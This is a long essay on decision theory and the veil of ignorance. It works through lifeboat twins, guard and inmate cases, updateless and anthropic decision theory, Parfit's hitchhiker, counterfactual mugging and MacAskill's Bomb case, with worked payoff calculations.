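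The same problem can arise for one person. Someone might face a button on two occasions, need to press it on exactly one of them, and have no memory of the first occasion during the second. They can do no better than toss a coin each time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, find no sharp distinction between an agent who forgets, several copies of one agent, and symmetric players who follow symmetric strategies.

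### What a life jacket is worth

If one twin is randomly given a red life jacket and the other a blue one, and both know this, they can adopt the policy "climb in if your jacket is red, hold back if it is blue". One twin is then sure to live, and each has a 1/2 chance of survival before he gets his jacket, twice his chance with the coins.

The colour only has to differ between the twins, and has nothing to do with which of them deserves the seat or needs it more. Suppose each twin sees red half the time, and the two see different colours with probability c. If both follow the policy of climbing in only when they see red, each survives with probability c/2.

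- If both twins watch the same coin, they always see the same result, so c is 0 and both die.
- If each tosses a coin of his own, c is 1/2 and each survives with probability 1/4.
- If they draw lots from a bag that holds one red and one blue pebble, c is 1 and each survives with probability 1/2.

Private coins, then, are just an unreliable way of creating a difference between the twins. If the twins can talk, they can make the method more reliable by tossing their coins and calling out the results until these differ. Whoever called heads then climbs in. After five rounds they would still be tied only about 3% of the time. Talking doesn't help perfect copies whose coins always agree, because their results would never differ.

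The twins can also use a difference in their positions. If they face each other with the raft off to one side, it is on one twin's left and the other's right, so the rule "climb in if the raft is on your left" saves one of them. If the round raft lies directly between them, it is straight ahead of both and the rule is useless. It doesn't help a twin to know that "I am here and he is over there" either, since the other twin knows the same thing about himself.

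Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which players benefit even from a signal that is the same for both. Two players who cannot communicate each pick yellow, blue, green or red. If they match on red, each gets 10. If they match on any other colour, each gets 12, and if they fail to match, both get nothing. Nothing distinguishes the three better colours, so picking among them at random yields 12/3 = 4 on average, and the players do better to choose red. With a device that picks one of the three colours and announces it to both, each can get 12. On the raft, an announcement to both twins is useful only if it can refer to one of them. The twins need a way to assign one to climb in and the other to hold back, such as drawing lots.

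Drawing lots treats the twins equally ex ante and very unequally ex post. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that societies already accept this combination in some policies, notably in randomised experiments, which are informative because similar people receive different treatments. It also quotes the economists Atkinson and Stiglitz, who wrote in 1980 that some would call the ex ante criterion unacceptable, even unconstitutional, as a basis for taxation. Whatever its merits for taxes, that view is hard to apply to the lifeboat, because the twins fare equally ex post only if both die.

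### Hiding the colour from the valuation but not from the policy

A veil of ignorance hides information from the person who compares policies. The policy can still use that information. These are the values of the four possible policies if both twins follow the same one:

| Policy | Before the jackets | To the twin in red | To the twin in blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb in whatever the colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
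| Climb in only if red | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Climb in only if blue | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Hold back whatever the colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the twins value the policies without using their colours, they want one of the two middle rows. They still have to look at their jackets to carry out either policy, and doing so saves one of them. But if each twin also uses his colour to value the policies, the twin in red chooses "climb in only if red", the twin in blue chooses "climb in only if blue", and both climb in and drown.

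Tewolde and colleagues make a similar point about chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. With their payoffs, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and loses 0.1 on average in the equilibrium that treats them alike. In the unequal equilibria, only one driver swerves. If each driver picks the unequal equilibrium that favours himself, neither swerves and each loses 10.

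McAllister's notation for updateless decision theory separates the information used to choose a mapping from the information used to act on it. The value of a mapping f is EU(f), which contains no input, while the agent's act is f\*(X), where f\* is the best mapping and X is the input. A veil that hides X affects only EU(f). People behind a veil therefore have no general reason to prefer rules that ignore what it hides, just as a hospital writing a protocol in advance has no reason to make it ignore test results.

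McAllister defines f\* as the mapping with the highest value, as though there were only one. Before the jackets are handed out, the two middle rows have the same value, and the twins may both die if they break the tie differently. Because they use the same procedure, they will break it the same way if the procedure relies on something they both see alike, such as alphabetical order. "Blue" comes before "red", so the twin in blue would climb in. Two strangers who each pick one of the best policies may pick different ones.

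If the twin who must hold back is sure that the other will climb in, he gains nothing by breaking the policy, because he would only capsize the raft. This makes the jackets a better basis for a plan than private coins. But he also loses nothing by breaking it, so a selfish twin who thought the other might hesitate would climb in.

Information about the players' needs works in the same way. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, two robots on the same team arrive at a resource that only one of them can use. The resource is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to a robot with low need. The two levels of need are equally likely, and each robot knows only its own. A robot can act cautiously or aggressively. If both are cautious, one gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource. If both are aggressive, they destroy it.

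A single plan written for both robots before either knows its need can still depend on that need. A robot with low need should always be cautious. If a robot with high need is aggressive with probability p, the team's expected payoff is

5 + p/2 − 1.5p²

The term p/2 is the gain from sending the resource to the needier robot when their needs differ, and 1.5p² is the loss from collisions when both needs are high. The best value of p is 1/6, which gives about 5.04, barely above the 5 the robots get by always being cautious.

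The robots would do better if they were numbered. If robot 1 is aggressive when its need is high and robot 2 is always cautious, the payoff is 5.25. The numbering is unrelated to which robot needs the resource more, but it removes the risk of collision, which is worth more here than letting both robots act on their needs. If each robot could see the other's need, the team could get 5.5.

### When one twin is the stronger swimmer

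In the third version, the raft again has one seat, but one twin is a strong swimmer who would survive in the water with probability 0.6. The other can barely swim and would certainly die there. The strong twin reaches the raft first and decides who gets the seat.

| Who gets the seat | Strong twin survives | Weak twin survives | Value if one is equally likely to be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weak twin | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
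| The strong twin | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Whoever wins a fair lottery | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

A twin who doesn't know which swimmer he is would give the seat to the weak one. A lottery is worse because it ignores how well each twin swims, and so sometimes gives the seat to the one who needs it less, though ignoring this may make it look more impartial. If a veil kept the twins' strengths out of both the policy and the valuation, the lottery would be the best they could do, and each twin's chance of survival would be 0.15 lower.

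A strong twin who knows his strength survives with probability 0.6 without the seat and 1 with it, so he prefers keeping the seat to holding a lottery, and a lottery to giving the seat away. If the chooser has probability q of being the strong twin, he survives with probability 0.6q + (1 − q) when the seat goes to the weak twin and q when it goes to the strong one. Giving it to the weak twin is better for him if q is below 5/7, or about 0.71. If the strong twin survives in the water with probability s, the threshold is 1/(2 − s). It is about 0.95 when s = 0.95, and reaches 1 only if the strong twin is certain to survive without the seat.

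The strong twin needs a reason beyond self-interest to follow the policy that is best ex ante only because he got to the raft first and controls the seat. If both twins arrived together and had to choose at the same moment, the weak twin would have nothing to lose by climbing in. A strong twin who expected this would hold back for selfish reasons, because he would have a 0.6 chance of surviving in the water and none on a capsized raft. The policy would then need no veil of ignorance to support it.

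That reason depends on setting q to 0.5, and in this version it is less clear where the 0.5 comes from. In the rescue case, a wave could have thrown either twin into the boat, and a minute earlier neither knew which it would be. The same would be true here if the twins were equally good swimmers until one of them, at random, got a cramp. But the strong twin may always have known that he was the stronger swimmer. In that case, if he had been asked years ago to agree to give the seat to the weaker swimmer, he would have had the same selfish reason to refuse as he has on the raft.

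According to Emmons and colleagues, choosing a plan behind the veil is the same problem for every player when all of them are equally likely to end up in any given situation. Their taxis meet this condition if each taxi's type and starting place are equally random, but this twin does not. The strong twin could say that he might have been the weak one, because a childhood illness could have struck him instead of his brother. If so, there was once a real chance, but it was settled before he could choose anything, and he has never had to act without knowing the result. If he still counts it as a possibility with even odds, he should give up the seat, since that gives 0.8 against 0.5 for keeping it. If he counts only what he has at some time been unsure of, his q has always been 1 and he keeps the seat.

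## Whose payoff counts behind the veil?

A selfish twin who chooses before the coin toss counts both the guard's payoff and the inmate's, because either might be his. The lifeboat twins treat their chances of survival the same way. A guard who is still lenient after the toss counts a loss that only his brother can now suffer.

Concern for the inmate has the same effect on the sum as uncertainty about which twin is the inmate. Suppose a guard who knows his role weights his brother's losses by w and his own by 1. Leniency is worth −10 to him and severity −100w, so he is lenient if w is above 0.1. A selfish twin who thinks he is the guard with probability q is lenient if (1 − q)/q is above 0.1, which is the same condition with the odds of being the inmate in place of w. A guard who cares about his brother as much as himself therefore makes the same choice as a selfish twin before a fair toss.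 Anyone who asks a selfish guard to reason from behind the veil has to explain how this differs from asking him to stop being selfish.

### Values that contain the word "me"

Indexical values are preferences that refer to "me" or "now". Scoring an outcome by such preferences requires the whole history of the world and a pointer to the person doing the scoring, a combination philosophers call a centred history. If the twins are Tom and Tim, and Tom becomes a lenient guard, the same history is worth −10 with the pointer on Tom and 0 with the pointer on Tim.

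Two agents can state their values in the same words and still want different things. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. If each replaced "my country" with the country's name, their views would no longer be identical.

Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) puts indexical values at the top of a list of open problems. Dai objects that they are not stable under reflection, so an agent who has them and thinks ahead would prefer different ones. A comment under his earlier post *Where do selfish values come from?* gives a simple example. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. If the egoist thinks she is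 equally likely to become either copy, she expects 0.5 units from a policy of taking the 1 and 1 unit from a policy of giving the 2. But the copy who gets the choice compares 1 unit for itself with nothing, and takes the 1. The egoist can foresee this, so she would like to become a different kind of agent before she is copied.

UDT avoids the problem by definition. Its utility function takes whole histories as input, with no pointer to which person in them is the agent, so a UDT agent cannot favour the guard's payoff just because he is the guard. Dai writes that UDT "solves" the problem, using quotation marks because people do seem to have indexical values, which UDT leaves out.

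A UDT agent can still be selfish in another way. Tom could care about Tom, by name, in every history. He would then count Tom's losses as guard and as inmate, each with a prior probability of 0.5, ignore Tim's losses, and choose leniency at −5 over severity at −50. This kind of selfishness needs no pointer, so reflection doesn't change it. It makes a guard lenient only if he also declines to update on the coin, and whether he should update is a separate question from whose payoff he cares about.

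*Where do selfish values come from?* considers three designs for a selfish agent:

- The agent values only what it perceives.
- The agent has a fixed utility function that includes a detailed description of itself.
- The agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

Tom's concern for Tom fits the middle design. A guard built to the last design would care about both twins until he learned his role, and would then stop caring about his brother. Dai points out that this agent and the one that values only its own perceptions would both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so neither is stable under reflection. The middle design is stable, but Dai doubts that it describes people, since nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain.

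A commenter replies that a brain could use just a pointer. A computer can store the position of some data on its disk instead of the data itself. The stored position leads to the right data on that computer, but to something else on another machine. This works well enough for Tom and Tim, who have always been two people. It doesn't help the egoist, because after the copying two pointers will lead to two different copies, and nothing in her present values determines which of them she meant.

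Using names also weakens the link between the twins. If Tom's procedure aims at Tom's welfare and Tim's aims at Tim's, then strictly speaking they are running different procedures, and the argument that they must choose alike is no longer conclusive. As with twins who are merely similar, this is a bigger problem for a twin who follows functional decision theory than for one who follows evidential decision theory.

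### A commitment made with closed eyes

Dai has used a harsher case, in which neither of two copies knows which one she is. A woman must take one of two boxes. The left box is free and the right box costs, say, $100. Beforehand, a predictor runs a simulation of her to predict her choice. If the simulated woman takes the right box, he puts a bomb in the left one. If she takes the left box, he leaves it empty. He is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. The simulated woman always sees a bomb in the left box, so a woman who sees a bomb may be the real one or the simulated one.

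While her eyes are closed, she wants to bind herself to take the left-hand box whatever she sees. If she is the real woman, her simulation will have been bound too, so the box is almost certainly empty and she saves $100. Then she opens her eyes and sees a bomb. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, the left-hand box will kill her. Since she cares only about herself, she now wants to pay the $100 and regrets having bound herself.

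UDT still recommends the left-hand box. Its utility function counts what happens to the real woman whichever of them is choosing, so in effect it makes the simulated woman altruistic towards the real one. Dai concedes that this is intuitively the wrong answer for someone with indexical values, and that this is a real defect when the theory is applied to people rather than to machines whose values a designer can pick.

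One could say that her only mistake was failing to commit in time. Dai answers on her behalf that she did not commit, and that taking the right-hand box is rational given what she cares about. He says he doesn't know how to reply to this unless someone can show that her values are wrong.

*in defense of anthropically updating edt* (2024) generalises the point. It grants that a hypothetical predecessor, choosing a plan before knowing who he would be, would see a mistake in the decider's present choice, but replies that "that's just not my perspective". It draws support from the philosopher Brian Hedden. When separate people each act rationally, the result can be predictably worse for all of them, and nobody concludes that one of them must have been irrational. Hedden holds that the same is true of one person at different times. On this view, the twin before the toss and the guard after it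 are two deciders with different information, and the guard has no more duty to carry out the twin's plan than a stranger's.

Dai replied in the comments that an agent who foresees such conflicts should change himself, if he can, so that he no longer updates or has indexical values. Agents who made that change would pass it on to their later selves and to whatever they built. Agents without indexical values might then make nearly all the decisions in the universe, and it would be odd if almost nobody used the correct way to choose.

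The post's author was not troubled. Those agents refrain from updating because a predecessor bound them to, and he has no such predecessor. He accepts that he should bind his future self, but only on the basis of what he believes when he does so.

This last qualification matters a lot for the guard. If he rewrites himself before the toss, he fixes q at 0.5 and will be lenient. If he rewrites himself after the toss, he fixes q at 1 and will keep to the policy that is best for someone who is certainly the guard, which is severity. A selfish guard who wants stable values can therefore get them without becoming any kinder to his brother. So the instability of indexical values is a good reason to commit early, but a much weaker reason for someone who didn't commit early to act as if he had.

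Dai thinks people can also "rewind", or return to values they held earlier. A machine that ran a fixed decision theory would judge any change to itself by its present values, so it would freeze them. People judge themselves by something less definite, which Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy". A guard might decide that he was wrong to narrow his concern when he learned his role, and go back to the values he had before. Dai notes that the guard could also reason that his 15-year-old self would have bound him if he had known about updateless reasoning, and that he should now correct that oversight. But if he rewinds to before his first observation, he is no longer selfish at all. The guard's present values give him no reason to rewind, and Dai doesn't say whether people should freeze their values, rewind them or leave them unstable.

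As a compromise, the woman who sees the bomb could adopt UDT from that moment with a new utility function that counts only copies who made no commitment and saw a bomb. Under UDT, she would then take the right-hand box. Dai sees nothing wrong with the reasoning but says that she would have become selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and that people have no reliable way to bind themselves to such a change.

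### When copies care about one another

Armstrong instead makes the copies' attitudes to one another part of the description of the problem. In one of his cases, a fair coin toss produces one copy of an agent on heads and two on tails, in identical rooms. Each copy can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay for it?

Philosophers usually begin with the probability that a copy should give to tails. Some argue for 1/2, since the coin is fair and she was bound to find that at least one copy existed. Others argue for 2/3, since two of the three positions she might be in are tails positions. Armstrong uses neither figure. He keeps the coin's original odds, notes that identical copies will all decide alike, and asks what each copy values. With x as the price of the coupon:

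| What a copy cares about | Value of a policy of buying | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
| The total welfare of all copies | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 1.5x | £0.67 |
| The average welfare of the copies that exist | ½(1 − x) − ½x = 0.5 − x | £0.50 |
| Herself, identified by her body | ½(1 − x) − ¼x = 0.5 − 0.75x | £0.67 |
| Herself, identified by her psychology | ½(1 − x) − ½x = 0.5 − x | £0.50 |

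The two selfish rows differ in how they treat heads, when only one copy exists. Armstrong calls the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If Sleeping Beauty identifies herself by her body, then on heads there is an even chance that Snow White exists instead of her, and she doesn't care about Snow White's loss. If she identifies herself by her psychology, whoever exists on heads counts as her. Armstrong notes that the bodily view requires her to reason from behind a veil, and he doubts that someone behind a veil can be ignorant of whether she exists.

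If a copy cares about average welfare, the highest price she will pay for the same coupon on the same coin toss also depends on which bystanders she includes in the average. With no bystanders, it is £0.50. If she includes one person who exists however the coin lands, it rises to about £0.57. With ten such people it is about £0.65, and it approaches £0.67 as the number grows.

For copies who care about a common total or average, Armstrong can justify these prices by supposing that an earlier self commits them all. This doesn't work for selfish copies, whose preferences conflict because each wants the gains for herself. For them he relies on the principle that agents should decide alike in any two set-ups with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs. A causal decision theorist could object that this assumes the copies may treat their choices as linked. Armstrong responds by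 regarding the principle as a deal that all selfish agents would like everyone to follow. But the policy of leniency also looked like such a deal to both twins before the toss, and a guard who has seen the coin will ask what he now gains from it.

Anthropic decision theory extends the method to agents who are not identical. It uses linkings, which are restrictions on the combinations of choices that two agents can make, such as "we will both choose the same way". A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins, "we will both choose the same way" is self-confirming, because both will cooperate if they believe it, but "we will choose differently" is not, because identical agents who believed it would still make the same choice. An agent who follows the theory accepts any self-confirming linking that the other agent would also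 accept, and then maximises expected utility using the original odds.

Armstrong presents this extension as a practical proposal, not as an account of what rationality requires. Agents who differ may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, so the theory is incomplete without an agreed method of division. A guard and an inmate who already know their roles would find it especially hard to agree on one.

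In the prison case, unlike the coupon case, the number of people doesn't depend on the coin, so it makes no difference whether a twin cares about the total or the average payoff. Leniency is better on both measures, with a total of −10 and an average of −5, compared with −100 and −50 for severity. A twin who is selfish by name gets the same −5 and −50 if he uses the coin's original odds. Only a guard who counts just his own payoff in the world he knows he is in chooses severity.

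If Armstrong is right, people who seem to disagree about the probability of tails may instead differ in what they care about. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this as another open problem, because it seems to sidestep the original question and doesn't explain where the preferences come from. *in defense of anthropically updating edt* objects more strongly, arguing that what a person believes about a coin should not depend on whether she is selfish or on which decision theory she accepts.

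Keeping beliefs and values separate has a drawback for his view. Suppose a copy gives tails a probability of 2/3 and, as an evidential agent who cares about both copies, also counts the winnings twice on tails. She will pay up to £0.80 for the coupon, since ⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓x is positive below that price. Judged by the original odds, a policy of buying at £0.75 loses 12.5p on average. Critics say she has counted the second copy twice, once in her probabilities and once in her payoffs, and they can construct pairs of bets on which she is certain to lose. The author replies that an agent who is there before the coin toss can commit herself not to take both bets. If she was not there before the toss, the loss appears only from a standpoint she has never occupied. This reply is as strong here as it was for the guard, and it has the same limit, since it does not help an agent who was there beforehand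 and failed to commit.

### Equal chances, or no chances at all

In theories of justice, the theorist has to decide what the parties should believe about their chances of ending up in each place, because no coin toss assigns the places. John Harsanyi gave each party an equal chance of being anyone. A party who maximises expected utility will then favour whichever arrangement gives the highest average utility, so Harsanyi concluded that the veil supports utilitarianism. He also required the chooser to imagine having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Including tastes makes a large difference when people want different things from life, though it makes none for twins.

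John Rawls gave his parties no probabilities at all. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that they would compare the worst position under each arrangement and choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule known as maximin. For one guard and one inmate, the two methods agree. They can disagree when there are more guards than inmates, or when the inmate is badly off already:

| Case | Average, lenient | Average, severe | Worst position, lenient | Worst position, severe |
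|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard, one inmate | −5 | −50 | −10 | −100 |
| Nineteen guards to each inmate | −9.5 | −5 | −10 | −100 |
| One guard, one inmate; prison itself costs the inmate 200 and leniency costs the guard 150 | −175 | −150 | −200 | −300 |

Harsanyi's chooser is lenient only in the first case. A chooser who uses worst-case reasoning is lenient in all three, and would be even with a million guards per inmate, because she ignores how many people hold each position. In the last case, she also ignores the guard's loss of 150, since a guard who has lost 150 is still better off than any inmate.

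Suppose that the lifeboat sinks nine times in ten with both twins aboard. Rescue then gives each twin a 0.1 chance of surviving, while rowing away gives one twin a chance of 1 and the other a chance of 0. A chooser who looks at the worst-placed twin's chance of survival must prefer rescue, even though it lowers the average chance from 0.5 to 0.1. If she looks instead at the worst possible outcome, she is indifferent, because somebody may drown either way. "The worst case" can therefore mean either the worst position or the worst outcome, and the choice between them affects which option she prefers.

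Rawls would not have accepted the lifeboat as a fair test of maximin. He meant the rule for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale choices. He thought it reasonable only in unusual conditions: the parties have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the alternatives might leave them with lives they could hardly accept. The twins know that their coin is fair, so they don't meet the first condition. A theorist who wants the veil to hide the odds as well as the twins' roles needs a further argument.

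Neither method changes what a selfish guard chooses if he knows his role. He has only one position to consider, so the average and the worst case are the same.

Between the average and the worst case there is room for a chooser who knows the odds but gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Lara Buchak argued in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) that people choosing for others should be cautious in this way, and that the resulting principle gives more weight to the interests of those who are relatively worse off. Her theory starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. If that function squares the probability, the two policies are worth:

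Lenient: −10 + 10(1 − q)²

Severe: −100 + 100q²

For a cautious chooser, leniency is better when q is below about 0.95, compared with 0.91 for Harsanyi's chooser, who maximises the average. So with fifteen guards to each inmate, the cautious chooser would be lenient where Harsanyi's would not, and would switch to severity at nineteen. Jacob Nebel objected in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that when the outcomes for society are themselves uncertain, this reasoning can recommend one option over another that every individual rationally prefers. Rawls denied that his argument depended on the parties having any special dislike of risk. The dispute hardly matters in the simple prison case, because at even odds any degree of caution favours leniency.

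### Letting the choice count as evidence

Harsanyi's chooser can assume that one rule will govern everyone, but Rawls could not assume this so easily when he turned to saving between generations. His parties all belong to the same generation and don't know which one it is. Earlier generations have already saved or failed to save, and the parties' decision can't change that. If they care only about themselves and consider only the effects of their decision, they will save nothing, because saving would leave them with less and bring them no benefit. Rawls first dealt with this by assuming that the parties care about their descendants. Later he required them to choose a principle that they would want earlier generations to have followed.

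Mogensen (2025) instead proposes changing the decision rule so that the parties treat their own choices as evidence. Suppose there are ten generations. A generation that saves loses 10, and the next one gains 100. A party who considers only the effects of her choice compares −10 with 0 and does not save. But the other generations behind the veil reason just as she does. Her decision to save is therefore evidence about her own position, because it makes it likely that the generation before hers saved too and that she inherited something. She has a 0.9 chance of not belonging to the first generation, so her expected payoff is 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 if she decides to save and 0 if she decides not to.

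The evidential twin before the toss reasons the same way. In both cases the chooser can be entirely selfish, so the proposal avoids Rawls's assumption about caring for descendants. But it still depends on the veil, because a generation that knows it is the first can't learn from its own saving that it inherited anything, just as the guard can't learn that someone will be lenient to him.

### What people judge after imagining the veil

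Huang, Greene and Bazerman ran seven experiments with a total of 6,261 participants to test whether veil-of-ignorance reasoning changes people's judgements about particular dilemmas. They preregistered four of the experiments. Participants in the main condition first considered a dilemma as if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. They then answered the ordinary version of the same dilemma, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had not done the exercise.

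One of the dilemmas was the footbridge case, in which pushing one man off a bridge would stop a trolley from killing five others. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six has a five in six chance of surviving if the man is pushed, and a one in six chance otherwise. Participants who first reasoned this way were more willing to approve of pushing him. The exercise had a similar effect on a policy question about whom self-driving cars should protect, and on the medical dilemma and the choice of charity described earlier. The researchers tested several other explanations, including anchoring, practice with probabilities and ordinary perspective-taking, and concluded that these did not account for the effect.

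The exercise used Harsanyi's kind of veil, in which participants imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. The option that saves more people then also gives each participant the best odds, so the results don't show what people would choose without probabilities, as in Rawls's version. The participants also weren't in the guard's position. The donors, for instance, were choosing between two charities, not between giving to a charity and keeping the money. The experiments are good evidence that imagining the veil changes how people judge, and that the change lasts at least until they answer the next question, but they don't show which judgement is right.

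## Why keep to a policy once it has turned out badly for you?

When the guard is lenient, his brother is better off. Other well-known cases involve only one person, who would have chosen a policy in advance and now loses by following it. With no brother to benefit, we can more easily see whether she has any selfish reason to keep to the policy.

### Paying for a rescue that has already happened

In 1984, Derek Parfit imagined that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight and the only other driver nearby could take him home. He has no money with him, so he promises a large reward when they arrive, but he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Decision theorists call this case Parfit's hitchhiker. Barnett says in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that a hitchhiker who follows CDT or EDT will not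 get home. If she did get home, she would keep her money, since the rescue would already have happened and paying couldn't make it more likely. She knows this in the desert, so her promise is insincere, and the driver can tell.

Suppose survival is worth 1,000,000 to the hitchhiker, the reward costs her 1,000, and the driver reads her correctly with probability r. If she will pay, he rescues her when he reads her correctly, so her policy has an expected value of 999,000r. If she won't pay, he rescues her only when he misreads her, so her policy has an expected value of 1,000,000(1 − r). If the driver is never wrong, the policy of paying is worth 999,000 and the policy of refusing is worth 0. Paying is the better policy whenever r is above about 0.50025.

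The person who hands over the reward has already gained from this policy. The guard has not gained from his in this way, because he would have been just as safe whatever his policy was.

Many people would pay out of gratitude, or because they had promised. To test a theory of self-interested choice, we have to suppose that she cares about neither. By the time she reaches her front door, the driver can't take the rescue back, so she is choosing between losing 1,000 and losing nothing.

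### Paying after losing a coin toss

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an agent who pays without having received anything. In Barnett's version, called the Curious Benefactor, a wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $5. If it lands heads, he gives her $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid the $5 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains the game and asks her for the $5.

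Barnett works out what each policy is worth before the toss:

Paying: 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $499,997.50

Refusing: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = $0

Paying is the better policy whenever the psychologist is right with probability above 0.5000025, so he only has to predict slightly better than chance. After the toss, however, the agent compares losing $5 with losing nothing, so she should refuse according to both CDT and EDT.

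This is the guard's calculation with different numbers. Paying is better as long as the probability of tails is below about 0.999995, but an agent who has seen the coin land tails puts that probability at 1.

The agent would have gained from the policy if the coin had landed heads, but it didn't, so nobody has the million. A guard who knows his role can still be lenient for his brother's sake. The agent who loses the toss has no such person to care about, unless she wants the psychologist to have her $5. Nesov also rules out the possibility that she is helping another version of herself. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a coin toss can have different results in different branches, all of them real, but he stipulates that this coin landed the same way in almost all of them.

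A comment under Nesov's post describes a more familiar case. A contest has two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. One reader thought that you owe him the money because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that you have a friendship with Bob to protect and may want him to do the same again. Bob might also have given you the prize even if he had expected you not to repay him. So the feeling that you should repay Bob is weak evidence that you should pay the psychologist.

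The agent's position would be quite different if the psychologist asked for $5 however the coin landed, and then gave her $1,000,000 if he predicted that she would also have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays ends up with $999,995, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. An evidential agent would pay even after seeing the coin, because paying on tails is evidence that she would have paid on heads, and the million still depends on that. In the original game, once she sees tails, she knows that she will get nothing whatever she does.

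### Taking the box with the bomb

The woman in the last section who tried to commit herself with her eyes closed faced a version of Bomb, a case MacAskill (2019) introduced in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his original version, both boxes are open from the start, and she can see that the free left one holds a bomb, which would burn her to death. The right one still costs $100. The predictor, whose error rate is again one in a trillion trillion, is long dead but left a note saying it had predicted she would take the right box. She is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor. MacAskill treats her as certain about everything relevant, so she doesn't wonder whether she is the predictor's simulation.

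According to FDT, she should take the left box. Suppose she values her life at $10 million, meaning she would pay up to $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. A policy of taking the left box exposes her to a 10⁻²⁴ risk of death, an expected loss of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. A policy of taking the right box costs $100 every time. The left box would be the better policy even if she valued her life at a trillion trillion dollars. But now that she sees a bomb in the left box, taking it would mean losing a life she values at $10 million, while the right box still costs $100.

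This verdict depends on a detail that MacAskill left open. Dai pointed out in the comments under MacAskill's essay that the simulated woman might have seen an empty left box instead of a bomb. In that case, the prediction depends only on what she does when the box is empty. The best policy is to take the left box if it is empty and the right box if the left one holds a bomb, so even under UDT she should save her life. Under UDT, she has to burn only if the prediction was about what she would do on seeing a bomb. The rest of this section assumes that it was.

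The person who gains from this policy is the woman who finds an empty box and saves $100. A woman who sees the bomb can't be that person, just as the agent who sees tails can't be the one who wins the million. The four cases compare as follows:

| Case | What the agent gives up | Chance of this under the policy | What the policy is for | Who has it when she pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | The reward | Close to 1 | Being rescued | She does |
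| Curious Benefactor | $5 | 0.5 | Winning $1,000,000 | Nobody |
| Bomb | Her life | 10⁻²⁴ | Saving $100 | Nobody |
| Guard | 10 | 0.5 | Avoiding a loss of 100 | The guard's brother |

### The objection that only the actual situation matters

MacAskill bases his criticism on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if an agent is certain which state the world is in and what each of her acts would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility for this, because nothing is uncertain. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy the principle.

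By this principle, the hitchhiker should keep her money, the agent who lost the toss should keep her $5, and the woman should take the right box. A selfish guard should be severe. It makes no difference how large the loss is or whether the agent has already benefited from the policy.

One could object that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill replies that a similar principle would cover near-certainty. His argument in Bomb doesn't require even near-certainty. If the woman's life is valued at $10 million, she should pay the $100 if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 100,000 chance that the left box will kill her.

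Schwarz makes the same objection about blackmail. In his example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, this person should refuse, because someone who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz answers that the person is being blackmailed, and that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

Defenders of FDT often reply that agents who follow it do better. Schwarz points out that this depends on whom one compares. Among people who have received the blackmailer's demand, those who pay do better, but if one also counts the people the blackmailer left alone, those who would refuse may do better. Among hitchhikers who have reached home, those who don't pay are $1,000 richer, but among all those stranded in the desert, those who would pay do far better. Among women who see a bomb, only those who take the right-hand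 box survive, but among everyone who faces the two boxes, those who would take the left-hand one save nearly $100 each on average. Counting who does better can't settle the dispute, because to choose the comparison group, one must already have decided whether to judge the agent before or after she learns her situation.

### Would she have wanted to bind herself?

An agent who refuses to pay might be going against what she wanted earlier. In the desert, the hitchhiker would have welcomed a device that forced her to pay on arrival. Even a causal agent would have used one, because it would have made her promise credible and so caused the driver to rescue her. She had this wish at a real moment in her life, when she knew the terms of the deal but before the driver rescued her.

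Nesov designed his case so that there was no such moment. In his version, the agent is asked for $100. If she had known about the game before the toss, she could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if she ever refused. But she hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so she never wanted to bind herself, though she would have wanted to if somebody had told her in time. The guard is closer to the hitchhiker here, since both twins knew about their toss beforehand.

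Suppose the agent in Bomb had heard about the boxes before seeing them. Whether she would have bound herself to take the left one depends on her decision theory. An evidential agent would have, because doing so would be excellent evidence that the box was empty. A causal agent would have reasoned that the predictor was dead and the bomb was either there or not, so she would have bound herself only if she already thought the chance of a bomb was below 1 in 100,000. But she should think a bomb very likely, since the predictor probably foresaw that a causal agent would take the right box.

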